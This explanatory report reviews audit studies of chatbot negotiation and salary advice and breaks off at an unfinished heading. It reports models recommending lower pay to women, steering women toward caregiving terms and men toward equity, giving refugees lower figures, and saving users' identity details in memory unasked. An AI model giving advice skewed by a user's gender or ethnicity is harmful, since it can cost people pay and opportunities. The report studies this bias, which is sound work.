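# Gender and ethnic bias in AI advice on negotiation and self-presentation

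## What is AI coaching, and how can its advice be gendered?

AI coaching is advice from a chatbot on preparing for or handling a negotiation, interview, meeting or written application. For example, a user might describe a job offer and ask what salary to request, or paste in an email to a manager and ask for a firmer version. Some AI coaching comes from specialist products and some from general chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, but the two differ little. Anthropic's *Career coach*, a sample instruction for developers, uses a few written rules to turn the company's general model into "Joe", the coach of an invented firm. A product built this way will probably keep the general model's tendencies.

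An AI coach's advice is gendered when it differs between users who differ only in apparent gender, and the same test applies to ethnicity. The difference may be a lower salary figure, a different list of benefits to ask about, or a softer verb in a draft. Researchers look for these differences with audit studies, in which they send a chatbot requests that are identical except for a signal of the user's gender or ethnicity, then compare the answers.

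### What people ask for

Pay is the best-documented topic. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026) estimates that US users sent nearly 3 million messages a day about wages and earnings in January and February 2026. The largest share, 26.3%, involved arithmetic, such as converting an hourly wage to a yearly salary. Questions about the pay of a specific role made up 18.5%, earnings from one's own business 18.4%, a specific role at a named company 11.0%, and an occupation or career in general 10.5%. Much of this is information that people seek before they ask for coaching. Someone who asks what nurses earn in Chicago has not yet asked how to bargain, but the answer may well determine the figure she has in mind when she negotiates.

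Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses a narrower definition, counting only conversations in which people ask what they themselves should do ("Should I…?") and leaving out requests for facts or general opinions. Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and classed some 38,000 of those, or 6%, as guidance. Professional and career matters made up 26% of the guidance conversations, second only to health. That is roughly 9,800 conversations, or about 1.5% of the filtered sample. The share of coaching is likely higher, because the definition excludes questions like "What does this job pay?" and perhaps requests like "Write my counter-offer".

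Preparation for interviews and meetings is harder to count because researchers group it into broader categories. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (2026) lists practical guidance and writing among the leading uses, but both cover far more than careers. At Microsoft, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with the company's Copilot assistant and found that "Work and Career" was the top topic on desktop computers between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m.

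Allwork.Space's *New Harris Poll And Ruth AI Study* (2026) reports on a June 2026 poll of 2,131 US adults, 45% of whom had used AI for career or work advice. One in three had used it for advice about money at work. 67% would let an AI agent do research before an interview, and 47% would let one handle a salary negotiation. The sponsor, Ruth AI, sells an AI career strategist to women, so it has a commercial interest in high numbers, but the poll used a nationally representative sample.

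Women and men seem to make broadly similar requests. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), search and work tasks top the list for both. Among OpenAI's wage messages, pay calculation was 3.2 percentage points more common for users with typically feminine names, and questions about particular companies were about one point more common for users with typically masculine names. Large differences in advice would therefore need an explanation other than what people ask.

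### The parts of an answer

A single coaching answer usually combines several kinds of advice, and a norm about gender or ethnicity can enter each kind in a different way. For example, in one of OpenAI's sample exchanges, an invented user has an interview for assistant store manager at a large Chicago retailer and asks what salary to expect and how to negotiate. The sample answer gives a local benchmark of about $48,530 a year and lists things to ask about, including bonuses, overtime status and the effect of staff shortages on hours. It then recommends citing the benchmark, tying the request to experience and asking about the whole package, and ends by offering to script the request.

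The estimate of market pay is the most factual part of the advice. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.4's answers with official 2024 wage statistics for US occupations, the average error was $101, and 99.8% of the figures fell within 10% of the benchmark. This was an easy test, since the prompt told the model to use an official source and asked only for national averages, but it shows that the question has a right answer. If a woman and a man ask about the same job in the same city and get different market figures, at least one figure is wrong, unless the model answered a different question, such as what women in that job earn.

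The opening ask, the first salary figure a candidate names, cannot be checked this way. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) points out that this figure depends on how aggressive to be as well as on what the market pays, and that there is no objective truth to test it against. Two advisers can agree on the market and still suggest figures $20,000 apart, and that difference could reflect an unstated assumption about how bold a particular user should be.

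AI coaching can also suggest employment terms to raise, such as equity, hours, leave, location and duties. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) regard this list as a way of setting the agenda, since an issue left off it may never come up in the negotiation. The list is also harder to police than salary, because pay-transparency rules have made base salaries easier to compare, while many other terms remain discretionary and private. Each suggestion, such as parental leave or stock options, looks sensible on its own, so any bias would lie in which terms are suggested to which candidates.

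Users can more easily question a chatbot's advice on tone than the tone of a text it drafts for them. A chatbot can recommend that the user state a figure and stop talking, or that she open with her enthusiasm for the team and then ask whether there is "any flexibility". A user who reads that recommendation can disagree with it. When the chatbot writes the email, the same recommendation is only implicit in the wording, and a busy person may send the email unedited.

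### Agentic and communal traits

Psychologists describe these differences in tone with two standard terms, "agentic" and "communal". In *Women at Work*, Heilman, Caleo and Manzi (2023) review research on bias at work and use these terms for the two clusters of traits that make up most gender stereotypes. Agentic traits, such as being bold, assertive, independent, competitive and ambitious, concern tasks and goals. Communal traits, such as being helpful, sensitive, nurturing and sympathetic, concern other people. Stereotypes associate men with agentic traits and women with communal ones, and they also depict each sex as lacking in the traits associated with the other.

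The review traces these beliefs to the traditional division of labour, with men as breadwinners and women as caregivers. The agentic and communal vocabulary can therefore describe the terms that advice lists as well as its tone, because equity and relocation fit the breadwinner's role and childcare support fits the caregiver's. *Towards gender-inclusive job postings* summarises research that compares job advertisements by counting words from agentic and communal lists. The same lists would work on a cover letter drafted by a chatbot.

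Gender stereotypes have changed less than the labour market has. Heilman and colleagues cite an analysis of US opinion polls from 1946 to 2018 in which the gap in perceived competence faded. But people associated agency with men about as much as before, and communion with women even more.

These beliefs can be descriptive norms, about what women and men tend to do, or prescriptive norms, about what others expect them to do. Koenig (2018), in *Comparing Prescriptive and Descriptive Gender Stereotypes About Children, Adults, and the Elderly*, measured both by asking US participants how typical 21 characteristics were of each sex and how desirable they were in each. For adults, participants thought women should be communal and avoid dominance, while men should be agentic and avoid seeming weak, emotional or shy. The rules for men were stronger and more numerous. People tend to react with surprise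 when someone breaks a descriptive norm, and with anger and backlash (a social or financial penalty) when someone breaks a prescriptive one.

In coaching, "women in this role usually open at $140,000" would be a descriptive statement, and "keep it warm, so that you don't come across as pushy" a prescriptive one. If an answer contains only a number, the reader can't tell which norm, if any, produced it. A lower opening ask for a woman could reflect what women have asked for in the past or a guess about how an employer would react to her. Checking the first requires data on what candidates request, while checking the second requires data on how employers treat them. The same distinction applies to ethnicity, although the stereotypes differ from group to group.

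### How a chatbot can tell who is asking

A chatbot can infer a user's gender from a name in an email signature or a pasted CV. OpenAI does not collect users' gender, and its analysts estimated it from first names for the usage statistics in *Signals individual data* (2026). Users also state their gender or ethnicity, or reveal it by mentioning a husband, a maternity leave, a women's college, a visa or a place of worship. Some languages mark the speaker's gender in ordinary adjectives. Dialect, spelling and the subjects of earlier messages offer weaker hints, and a voice or a photograph offers stronger ones. A memory feature can carry such details from one conversation into later ones. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users and found names and markers of social, economic and cultural identity among them. ChatGPT had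 saved 96% of the entries without a detectable request from the user, although OpenAI's policy is not to store sensitive details such as race unless the user asks. Any of these details can serve as a cue, but experiments are needed to show which ones change the advice.

### How an audit study works

Investigators in the civil-rights era used this method to test employers and landlords, with applicants who were alike in everything relevant except, say, race. Geiger and colleagues applied it to ChatGPT with a template about a recent graduate who is about to join Google as a programme manager. The template gives a degree, a university and two years of internship experience, and asks for an opening offer as a single dollar figure. In the employer's version, the two requests in a matched pair differ by one word, with "She" having the degree in one and "He" in the other. In the job seeker's version,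 they differ in the line that states the user's pronouns. The graduate is a persona, an invented user whose details the researchers control, so a systematic difference between the two sets of answers must come from the pronoun.

The word "systematic" matters because a chatbot seldom gives the same answer twice. A language model builds its reply piece by piece, normally choosing each piece at random from a weighted set of candidates, so the same request may produce $150,000 on one run and $158,000 on the next. Auditors therefore send each request many times, average the answers for each gender, and subtract one average from the other to get the gap. The gap's standard error measures how much it would typically vary if the researchers repeated the audit, and it shrinks as the number of answers grows.

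In their first experiment, Born and colleagues sent a chatbot 6,000 requests modelled on what mid-career and senior professionals had typed into a negotiation-coaching tool. The requests came from personas who stated their gender. On average, the chatbot recommended salaries $2,408 higher for men, with a standard error of $159. The gap is about fifteen times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

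A single pair of answers from the same experiment would have shown very little. With about 3,000 answers for each gender, a standard error of $159 implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly $6,200. The difference between one woman's answer and one man's would then have a standard deviation of about $8,700, more than three times the gap. If the differences follow a bell curve, the man gets the higher figure in about 61 pairs out of 100 and the woman in the other 39, so a single trial would have had a fair chance of suggesting a bias against men. By the same arithmetic, thirteen answers for each gender would leave a standard error as large as the gap, and an auditor would need about a hundred for each to detect the gap four times out of five.

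Geiger and colleagues sent each prompt thirteen times. They combined each pronoun condition with 50 university conditions and 19 majors, and asked the question from both sides of the negotiation, so each pronoun condition has 24,700 answers per model version. With samples that large, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant, so the size of a gap in dollars deserves as much attention as its significance.

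Researchers use other methods to compare the parts of an answer that are not numbers. For employment terms, they count how often each one appears in advice to women and to men, or have the model rank a fixed list of terms and compare the ranks. As with numbers, they collect many answers for each group, using requests that differ in only one respect.

Users cannot run this comparison on their own conversations because, as Born and colleagues observe, a candidate never sees what an otherwise identical candidate would have received. Asking again from a friend's account would add only one more reply, and replies vary widely. In the Harris survey, according to HR Dive, 43% of those who had asked AI for career or pay advice thought that their race, gender, ethnicity or sexual orientation had influenced the reply. Some of them may be right, but they cannot confirm it from their own conversations.

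## What do recent chatbots tell women and men to negotiate for?

The most detailed evidence comes from an audit that Born and colleagues published in October 2026. They found that chatbots recommend lower salary targets to women than to otherwise identical men. They also found that, when suggesting what to ask for, chatbots put more emphasis on flexibility, caregiving and well-being for women, and on financial rewards, mobility and advancement for men. The audit consists of two experiments with 86,000 requests in all. In the first, one model answered freely. In the second, four models ranked the same list of employment terms.

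### What one model brings up unprompted

The first experiment, which produced the $2,408 gap described above, used one of OpenAI's GPT models. Each persona had a stated gender, one of three occupations and one of two ages. That makes twelve kinds of persona, with 500 answers for each if the researchers split their 6,000 requests evenly. Varying occupation and age is useful because a gap that appeared only among young engineers, for example, would be weak evidence about other candidates.

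The requests were open-ended, so the employment terms in the answers came from the model. Born and colleagues extracted these terms, grouped them into a taxonomy and counted them for each gender.

A gap of $2,408 is 1.6% of a $150,000 salary, which a candidate would hardly notice. Some employment terms differed far more. Answers to women contained 80% of all mentions of childcare support and 69% of those of parental leave.

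These percentages are shares of mentions, not of answers. The first one, 80%, means that the model mentioned childcare support four times in advice to women for each time it did so in advice to men. It may have raised the subject in only a small part of its answers, so 80% is not the share of women it advised to ask for this support.

Researchers often compare two groups using an odds ratio, which is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in the other. The odds are the number of times the event happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. Suppose 1,000 of the 6,000 answers mentioned parental leave once each (an invented total). If 69% of the mentions were in answers to women, 690 of these answers went to women and 310 to men. Each gender received about 3,000 answers, so the odds are 690 to 2,310 for women, or 0.30, and 310 to 2,690 for men, or 0.12. The odds ratio is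 about 2.6, where 1 would mean no difference. The same 69% would give an odds ratio of 2.3 if only 100 answers mentioned parental leave, and about 5 if 3,000 did. A share of mentions is therefore only a rough guide to how differently the model treats women and men, unless one also knows how common the term is.

The model had no information about anyone's family or wishes, yet it raised these terms much more often for women. This also disadvantages men who want them. In a reply reported in *AI negotiation advice steers women toward caregiving benefits* (Wilson, 2026), Forbes contributor Kim Elsesser noted that the stereotyping also steers men away from caregiving. An expectant father has good reason to ask about leave, but the model mentioned it less than half as often for men as for women.

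### Four models and one list of terms

Free answers are hard to compare across models, since one model may suggest five terms and another fifteen. For the second experiment, Born and colleagues therefore drew up a list of 25 terms from the first experiment's taxonomy, and asked each model to rank them and recommend a salary. They sent 80,000 requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They also preregistered the experiment, meaning that they recorded their plans before collecting the data. Otherwise, with four models and 25 terms, it would have been easy to pick out striking results afterwards.

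The cue was also subtler, since the models received only a name and pronouns instead of a stated gender. The researchers took the names from earlier audits and also analysed the results name by name, because a single unusual name could distort the averages.

All four models recommended higher salaries to men than to women. The gap was $1,594 for Llama and $15,915 for Claude, and the pooled gap was $5,820.

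Born and colleagues have doubts about the pooled figure, which depends heavily on Claude. If each model supplied a quarter of the answers, the four models' gaps add up to $23,280, and Claude's gap is 68% of that. The other three gaps average about $2,455, very close to the gap in the first experiment. Since Llama's gap was the smallest, the gaps for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini must each lie between about $1,600 and $4,200. The pooled figure is therefore too high for these three models and far too low for Claude. Replacing Claude with a model like the other three would have cut the pooled figure by more than half.

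A difference of $15,915 is more than 10% of a $150,000 salary, enough to affect what a candidate earns if she takes the advice. It is unclear why Claude's gap was so much larger. The researchers list several possible sources of such gaps, including the text a model learns from, later training on human feedback, a developer's hidden instructions, and the way a model samples its answers. An audit of finished models cannot separate the effects of these sources.

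Men also received wider salary ranges. For example, if a chatbot suggested $150,000 to $180,000 to a man and $150,000 to $170,000 to a woman, the midpoints would differ by $5,000 but the highest figures would differ by $10,000. Comparing midpoints would therefore understate the gap for candidates who open at the top of the range.

### Which terms moved, and by how much

Remote work and parental leave ranked higher for women, while equity, relocation and severance ranked higher for men. This is the same division as in the first experiment, although here the cue was weaker and the list was fixed.

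The order of the requests could matter more than the salary figure. A candidate given a long list will probably raise only the first few, and an equity grant can easily be worth more than $2,408. Born and colleagues also point out that equity, mobility, visible assignments and access to clients can affect later earnings and promotion, so small differences in advice might add up over a career. But they have no data on careers, and they say testing the claim would require following people over time.

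Pay-transparency rules help users check only the salary a chatbot suggests. According to Wilson, 71% of job postings in Ontario included pay information by June 2026. A woman in Toronto who gets a low figure can therefore often compare it with the advertisement, but she can't see from it that the chatbot would have told a man with the same CV to make equity one of his top priorities.

For many of the 25 terms, though, the difference between women and men was small. If a term is in the top ten for 50% of men, an odds ratio of 1.2 would put it in the top ten for 54.5% of women, so most women and men would see much the same advice about it. With 40,000 rankings for each gender, even a difference of one percentage point would be statistically significant. Childcare support, which had a four-to-one split in the first experiment, is a much more serious case than a term whose rank differs by a fraction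 of a place.

Ranking also creates some differences automatically. The average position of 25 ranked terms is always 13, so when parental leave and remote work move up the list for women, other terms have to move down, even if the model has no specific tendency to rank equity lower for women. The lower place of equity and the higher place of parental leave are thus partly the same finding. The first experiment did not have this problem, because a model that writes freely can mention childcare to a woman without dropping anything else. A fixed list leaves out anything the researchers did not include, but it also makes the model rank terms it might never have mentioned, so the two experiments are more convincing together than either would be alone.

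### Caregivers and breadwinners

The researchers asked 500 US adults to rate how closely employment terms were associated with the roles of primary caregiver and breadwinner, then compared those ratings with how the models had treated the same terms. If the researchers had sorted the terms themselves, they could have fitted the labels to the results, since some terms, such as severance, do not obviously belong to either role.

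The two matched closely, with a correlation of −0.71 on a scale from −1 to 1. The negative sign reflects only the direction of the scales, since the models favoured a term less for women the more strongly people associated it with breadwinners. The ratings account for roughly half of the variation between terms (the square of the correlation). If the 25 ranked terms are the data points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.44 to −0.86, which leaves little doubt about the direction, but the relationship could be moderate or very strong.

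A correlation measures how closely the differences between women and men follow a pattern. It would be the same if every difference were ten times smaller, so the result is compatible with small effects on many terms. It does rule out that the models assigned terms to the genders at random, or that the differences followed an unrelated principle such as the cost of each term to the employer.

The match does not explain why the models behave this way. They may be guessing what a user would like to hear. Born and colleagues think the ratings suggest this, but say their design cannot establish it. It would be an unusual kind of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to go along with what a user believes or wants. Sycophantic models normally respond to opinions the user has expressed, and these personas had expressed none. Another possibility is that the models have learned what women and men ask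 for on average. The researchers argue that applying such averages to someone who has revealed nothing about herself would be statistical discrimination, even if the averages were correct.

### How far the results apply

The second experiment used names that Americans associate with white people, so its results can't show what advice a Black woman or a Latino man would get. Nor can we assume they would get the white persona's advice minus some fixed amount. Names also suggest age and social class. The crossed design and the name-by-name analysis reduce this problem but, as the researchers acknowledge, do not remove it.

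All the requests were in English and concerned jobs in the United States, and the 500 raters were American. The American setting matters most for the employment terms. American employers have wide discretion over parental leave, so it is natural to bargain over it. Where the law guarantees a long leave, there is less to ask for, and people may not associate the topic with the same family roles.

The personas also gave unusually little information about themselves, with nothing on children, partners or priorities, which left the models to fill in these details. A real user might write that she has no plans for a family and cares most about equity. A model would then probably move equity up her list, but the experiments do not test this or show how much a user would have to say before gender stopped affecting the advice. The personas probably best match people who ask short questions with little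 context.

The researchers also did not measure what people do with the advice. A woman may ignore a ranking that puts remote work above equity, or she may already have wanted remote work. The audit shows a difference in what the models recommend, but any loss of pay depends on how many users follow the recommendation and how employers respond.

### Newer models and related audits

No one appears to have published a repeat of these experiments on later models as of early December 2026. This matters because developers replace chatbots quickly. Born and colleagues say their results apply to the versions they audited, and warn against reading them as a lasting ranking of companies. Three other audits from August and September 2026 give some idea of how general the findings are, although none tests quite the same thing.

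The closest study is *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026), an audit that has a model in common with the second experiment. It asked nine models for salary estimates, expected raises, counter-offers and freelance prices on behalf of technology workers in India. In the counter-offer requests, a software engineer with two, five or eight years of experience has an offer at 70%, 100% or 130% of the market rate. The researchers stated the user's gender outright, using five categories that included non-binary people, trans women and trans men.

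GPT-5.4-mini, the model that both audits cover, gave figures that differed by 30.7% on average when two English requests differed only in gender. The gaps were smaller for the newer-generation models from other companies, at 11.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 8.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. These gaps cannot be compared with the much smaller American ones, because Nair and colleagues ignored the direction of each difference when they averaged. If a woman gets 10% more than a man in one scenario and 10% less in the next, their measure gives 10%, while the method of Born and colleagues gives zero.

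Much of the 30.7% is probably instability rather than a preference for one gender. The figure for GPT-5.4-mini was between 28% and 31% for every kind of identity in the audit, from religion to disability, which suggests that almost any change to the opening phrase could shift the answer by that much. The order of the genders was also only weakly consistent across scenarios. On a scale from 0 (no agreement between scenarios) to 1 (the same order every time), GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.10 in English. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.22 in English and 0.36 in Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use online, so its smaller gaps were more systematic.

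The direction of the gap also varied. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to give women lower figures than men, whereas Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, gave men lower figures than the average across genders. Rephrasing the question could change how the genders ranked. These results don't fit well with a simple rule that chatbots tell women to ask for less. All four models in the American audit favoured men on salary, but that agreement may depend on the country, the occupations or the wording of the requests.

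Newer models also look better in a different kind of test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asking them to judge job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose files were identical except for the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

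This is encouraging about hiring decisions but weak evidence about coaching. Developers have an obvious reason to look for discrimination when a model scores a CV, and a biased score is easier to recognise than a slanted list of employment terms, so a model could score CVs fairly and still give biased negotiation advice. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that applicants gained about as much from being first on a list as from any demographic difference. Order could also affect results with a list of 25 employment terms, though the effect would cancel out if women and men received the terms in the same orders.

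The third audit concerns options that a chatbot leaves out. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with and without a profile of the user. To measure whether a profile narrows the advice, they combined 50 personas with 100 open-ended questions and sampled each answer 20 times. For each question, they pooled the suggestions that the models had made to anyone, about 20 in total, and marked which were useful to each persona. They then counted how many useful suggestions a model consistently failed to mention.

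Profiles narrowed the advice, and Wang and colleagues report that female personas saw fewer of the higher-tier career options. This fits the American results on employment terms, though those concerned the order of a list and this finding concerns which options were on it. The comparison between women and men is also less controlled. Each persona had ten attributes, such as age, profession, education and health, and with only 50 personas, the women may have differed from the men in more than gender. Born and colleagues changed only the gender cue, so their study gives firmer evidence about the effect of gender itself.

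## Do other salary audits agree, and what do they show about ethnicity?

Other salary audits mostly agree that chatbots suggest lower figures for women than for men, though the gap is usually small and one large study found none. The evidence on ethnicity is weaker. Chatbots sometimes suggest lower figures for Black candidates than for white ones and sometimes higher, and the clearest differences involve refugees and people in poorer countries. These audits covered only pay, so they can't show whether the differences in employment terms that Born and colleagues found also appear elsewhere.

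### Salary offers for a named candidate

*What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) is an early audit of advice to employers. The researchers asked GPT-4 what starting salary a mid-sized firm should offer a candidate, and changed only the candidate's name. They used 40 names that Americans strongly associate with Black women, Black men, white women or white men. Every Black candidate had the surname Washington and every white candidate Becker. GPT-4 answered 100 times for each name, giving 2,000 answers for women and 2,000 for men in each version of the prompt.

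The candidate was a security guard, a software developer or a lawyer. The shortest prompt gave only the candidate's job and name. A longer one added that the candidate was 35 and had three years of experience, and the longest also gave a previous salary.

In all six prompts that didn't include a previous salary, GPT-4 suggested lower offers for women than for men. The gap was about $250 for security guards and about $1,000 for developers. Extra detail about a candidate does not always reduce the gap. For lawyers, it grew from $3,638 in the shortest prompt to $5,235, or 7.4% of the men's figure, when the prompt mentioned experience.

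The same six prompts show no consistent preference by race. Black candidates got higher offers in four of them and white candidates in two. The differences ranged from $1,340 in favour of Black developers to $2,110 in favour of white lawyers. The average difference was $17 in favour of white candidates.

That average doesn't show that Black women got the lowest offer of the four groups in four of the six prompts. For lawyers whose experience was stated, GPT-4 suggested $64,370 for Black women and $71,715 for white men, a difference of about 10%. The racial gap was also much clearer outside hiring. When Salinas and colleagues asked what to offer for a second-hand bicycle without giving any details about it, GPT-4 suggested an average of $154 for sellers with white names and $74 for sellers with Black names.

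When the prompt included the candidate's previous salary, every gap by gender or race fell below 0.5%, and the small gender gaps that remained favoured women. GPT-4 now offered candidates slightly more than they already earned. Its offer to lawyers was about $129,000, nearly twice what it had offered based on experience alone. The model relies little on its own judgement when the prompt gives it a number, which leaves little room for bias. But if a woman's last employer underpaid her, an offer based on her old salary carries the underpayment forward.

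This audit is now mainly of historical interest because it used a version of GPT-4 from late 2023. It also tested advice about a candidate rather than advice to her. A woman could lose money because of such advice even if she never uses a chatbot, but we can't infer from the result what advice she would get if she asked for coaching.

### ChatGPT on both sides of the table

In June 2024, Geiger and colleagues asked ChatGPT for salary advice from both sides of the negotiation. They adapted the earlier prompt for a graduate joining Google, replaced the names with pronouns, and sent 98,800 requests to each of four ChatGPT versions. The table shows the average gaps in dollars, with a minus sign where women got the higher figure.

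| ChatGPT version | "He" minus "she", candidate asks | "He" minus "she", employer asks | Candidate's figure minus employer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | $847 | $331 | $4,321 |
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | $783 | −$339 | $13,369 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $1,324 | $132 | $22,907 |
| GPT-4o | $809 | −$551 | $22,357 |

When the candidate asked, all four versions gave men more, by an average of $941, or roughly 1% of salary. When the employer asked, two versions favoured men and two favoured women. None of these gaps was significant at the unusually strict threshold Geiger and colleagues had set, but the two favouring women would have been significant at the conventional 5% level after their correction for multiple comparisons.

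Only the candidate's prompt had a sentence stating pronouns, so the results don't establish that ChatGPT was fair to employers' candidates and unfair to its own users. People who state their pronouns may differ from other people in age, politics or profession, and a model could respond to any of those differences.

The effect of the pronoun sentence supports this suspicion. In all four versions, candidates who gave she/her pronouns got higher figures on average than candidates who gave none. With the January 2024 version, including the sentence raised the average figure by $2,335 for women and $3,118 for men, so the gender gap of $783 was the difference between two increases. Candidates with they/them pronouns got the highest figures from that version, $3,936 more than those who left the sentence out. A woman who hid her pronouns to avoid bias would have gained nothing and might have lost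 money.

The gender gaps are also small compared with the other differences in the table. With GPT-4 Turbo, the recommended salary changed 17 times as much with whether theEMPLOYER or the candidate was asking as it did with the pronoun. Some of that is reasonable, because candidates should open high and employers low. The differences between model versions are harder to defend. GPT-4o recommended higher salaries to candidates than the oldest version did, by an average of about $20,000 according to Geiger and colleagues' text and about $34,000 according to one of their tables. Even the lower figure is 15 times the largest gap between "he" and "she". At the time, people without an account got GPT-3.5, so having an account affected the advice far more than gender did.

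Medians can exaggerate the gender gap. GPT-4o's median answer was $140,000 for men and $135,000 for women, but the averages differed by only $809. ChatGPT tended to answer in steps of $5,000, so a slight shift in how often it picks one round number over the next can move the median by $5,000.

### Black and tribal colleges as a cue

Geiger and colleagues did not state anyone's ethnicity, but some of their personas had attended historically Black colleges or tribal colleges, which serve Native Americans, and these names hint at ethnicity. The researchers used a regression, with both sides of the negotiation combined, to estimate how much naming each university raised or lowered the recommended salary compared with naming none.

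The disadvantage mostly shrank after GPT-3.5, but it did not disappear for every college. The average effect for the six Black colleges was −$2,487 in the older GPT-3.5 version, −$1,045 in the newer one, +$404 in GPT-4 Turbo and −$299 in GPT-4o. The three tribal colleges were among the lowest-ranked universities in both GPT-3.5 versions, rose to the top half in GPT-4 Turbo, and fell back to the bottom half in GPT-4o.

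A college's name also signals prestige, so it helps to compare colleges with the same national ranking. Florida A&M, a Black university, had the same 2023 ranking as the University of Alabama, and three of the four versions of ChatGPT gave Alabama's graduates higher salaries. But all four versions gave higher salaries to graduates of Howard, another Black university, than to those of the equally ranked University of Arizona. These are only two pairs, but they are evidence against a uniform penalty for Black colleges.

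The subject studied mattered more than any of this. Compared with a prompt that named no subject, GPT-4 Turbo added $7,557 for computer science and took off $20,502 for literature. Employers may have good reasons to pay more for technical skills. But women and men choose different subjects, so a model that ignores gender completely can still give unequal advice overall, and an audit that holds the subject constant will miss this.

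### Gender, ethnicity and migrant status

ChatGPT's memory feature made these questions more pressing in 2025, because a user's identity could now affect an answer without being in the request. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) examines which tasks reveal such bias.

Knowledge tests revealed almost no differences between identities. The researchers told each model to take on an identity ("You are a female") and answer 1,800 multiple-choice questions on subjects from physics to marketing. Of 720 comparisons between identities, five were significant, and only two remained so after correction for multiple comparisons. When the models graded answers from users who had stated their sex, every significant difference favoured women. The models were more likely to tell women that their answers were right, even when the answers were wrong.

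Salary advice, by contrast, differed significantly between personas in 111 of 400 comparisons. The user now wrote, for example, "I am a Hispanic person", and asked what opening salary to request for a junior or senior specialist's job in Denver. The jobs were in business administration, engineering, law, medicine and social sciences. Sorokovikova and colleagues collected 30 answers for each combination from Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus.

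Only 40 of the 400 comparisons were between women and men, though news reports treated this as a study of women's pay. Another 240 were between ethnic groups, and 120 were between expatriates, migrants and refugees. The counts differ because two sexes make one pair, four ethnicities make six and three kinds of migrant make three, with each pair compared across ten jobs and four models. The total of 111 is therefore weak evidence about any one of these categories.

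The researchers also report no correction for multiple comparisons in the salary experiment, although they applied one to the knowledge test. At a 5% threshold, about 20 of 400 comparisons would look significant by chance even if the groups did not differ. Chance would not plausibly produce the 111 significant results they found, so the models did treat some personas differently. But up to about 20 of the 111 could be false alarms, and there is no way to tell which.

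For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sorokovikova and colleagues found significant differences between women and men in four of the ten jobs: junior business administration, senior law, and both levels of medicine. They found significant differences by ethnicity in three jobs and by migrant status in nine. Expatriates tended to get the highest salary figures and refugees the lowest.

These counts don't show how large the gaps are in dollars, because they are based on the Mann–Whitney test, which checks only whether one persona's figures tend to rank above another's. The paper describes some of the gaps as substantial and charts the salaries, but it does not list the average gap for each group, so its results are difficult to compare with those of other audits.

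#### The combined personas

In a final test, the researchers combined the identities with the highest average salaries into a "Male Asian expatriate" and those with the lowest into a "Female Hispanic refugee". The first got significantly higher figures in 35 of 40 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about two significant differences, so the lack of a correction for multiple comparisons hardly matters.

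A more important problem is that the personas differ in gender, ethnicity and migration status at once. If the other models resembled Claude 3.5 Haiku, the contrast between expatriate and refugee might account for most of the result. The two labels also imply different careers. An employer often sends an expatriate abroad and pays accordingly, whereas a refugee may have had to start again without local experience or contacts. Advising a refugee to open with a lower request on those grounds is still statistical discrimination, but the result does not measure how gender and ethnicity combine.

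The pair is more informative about which ethnic groups did best. The researchers picked the extremes, so Asian personas must have averaged more than white ones, which doesn't fit a simple division between white people and minorities. The models may have learned average US earnings by group, or stereotypes about who works in well-paid professions, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

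### The $280,000 and $400,000 example

The best-known figures linked to this study do not come from its experiments. The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model told a female applicant to request $280,000 and a male applicant, in an otherwise identical prompt, to request $400,000. The article shows two screenshots and credits them to Ivan Yamshchikov, one of the paper's four authors. But o3 is not among the models in the paper, and the university's announcement two weeks earlier, THWS's *Artificial Intelligence Gives Women Lower Salary Advice* (2025), mentions neither o3 nor the two figures.

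The example is therefore a single answer for each gender, not a repeated result. Later reports made this less clear. For example, Women's Agenda's *AI chatbots often give gender biased salary advice* presents a medical specialist's figure as an illustration of the researchers' findings.

A second attempt got the opposite result. In Birchtree's *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs*, a blogger put the same prompt to o3 once for each gender and got the higher figure for the woman. The model's explanation was that female physicians earn 15–20% less than male ones, so she should open 5–10% above the local 75th percentile to make up for that. This is just as anecdotal as the original example, but it shows that a model can use a woman's gender as a reason to raise her opening ask.

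The vague job title probably made the answers unstable. For a senior specialist in medicine, Claude 3.5 Haiku's figures lay roughly between $110,000 and $140,000, while o3's were two or three times as high. A "specialist in medicine" could be an administrator, a technician or a surgeon, and pay varies widely even among physicians. If o3 based each answer on a slightly different job, two answers could easily be $120,000 apart for reasons unrelated to gender. Gender could also cause such a gap if o3 was more likely to treat a man as a surgeon.

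### Freelance rates without a gender gap

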